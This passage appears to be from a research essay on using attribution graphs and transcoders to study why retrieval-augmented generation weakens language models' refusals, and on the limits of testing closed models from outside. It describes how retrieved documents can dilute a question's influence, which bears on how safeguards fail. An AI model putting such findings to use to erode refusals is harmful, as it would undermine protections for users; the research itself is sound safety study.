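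The error terms can also hide where a refusal comes from. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a deliberately garbled request, almost everything the graph showed at the request's tokens was error, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace the source of the refusal features. The imitation also becomes less accurate in layers further from a change. One layer after a change, the effects in the imitation and in the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

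Newer work addresses some of these problems. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the graphs to explain attention. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (ICML 2026) identifies the signals that make a head attend to a particular token, without an imitation model or patching. *ADAG* (2026) automates the description of graphs for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, which could make it practical to compare hundreds of prompts. But a graph can be consistent with its imitation model and still make wrong predictions about the original, as *DifFRACT* (2026) points out for an image generator, so even more readable graphs need to be tested on the original model.

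Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) used attribution graphs to study RAG in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, but they examined wrong answers rather than lost refusals. They compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from Llama-3-8B on each of three question-answering benchmarks. Correct answers had longer paths through the network and drew more evenly on the input. When the documents mixed useful and distracting text, the question had less sustained influence on wrong answers than on correct ones, and the documents had more.

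A similar loss of the question's influence could weaken refusals. But the correct and incorrect answers came from different questions, so some of the differences may come from how hard the questions were. Guo and colleagues also held attention fixed, so their graphs can't show why the question lost influence.

### What outsiders can learn about closed models

Outside researchers usually can't see or edit a closed model's activations, so they can't use probes, patches or attribution graphs. They can still vary the documents and their length and order, if the service's terms allow harmful questions. Ok and Lee tested a closed Gemini model this way and found that step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect of prompt order by 83.4%.

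Even these tests are less controlled on a closed model than on an open one. The provider may add hidden instructions, rearrange or shorten the retrieved text, and block answers with a separate classifier. An outsider might then mistake the classifier's refusal for the model's. If the model's reasoning is hidden, it is also hard to tell whether the refusal failed before or during the reasoning.

Researchers can run the full study on an open model, but the results may not apply to a closed one, since the effect of retrieval varies so much between models. *circuit-tracer*, an open program for making attribution graphs, also works only on models that already have trained transcoders. A developer could run the proposed study on its own closed model and publish the refusal rates and average scores for each condition, without releasing the weights or any harmful answers.
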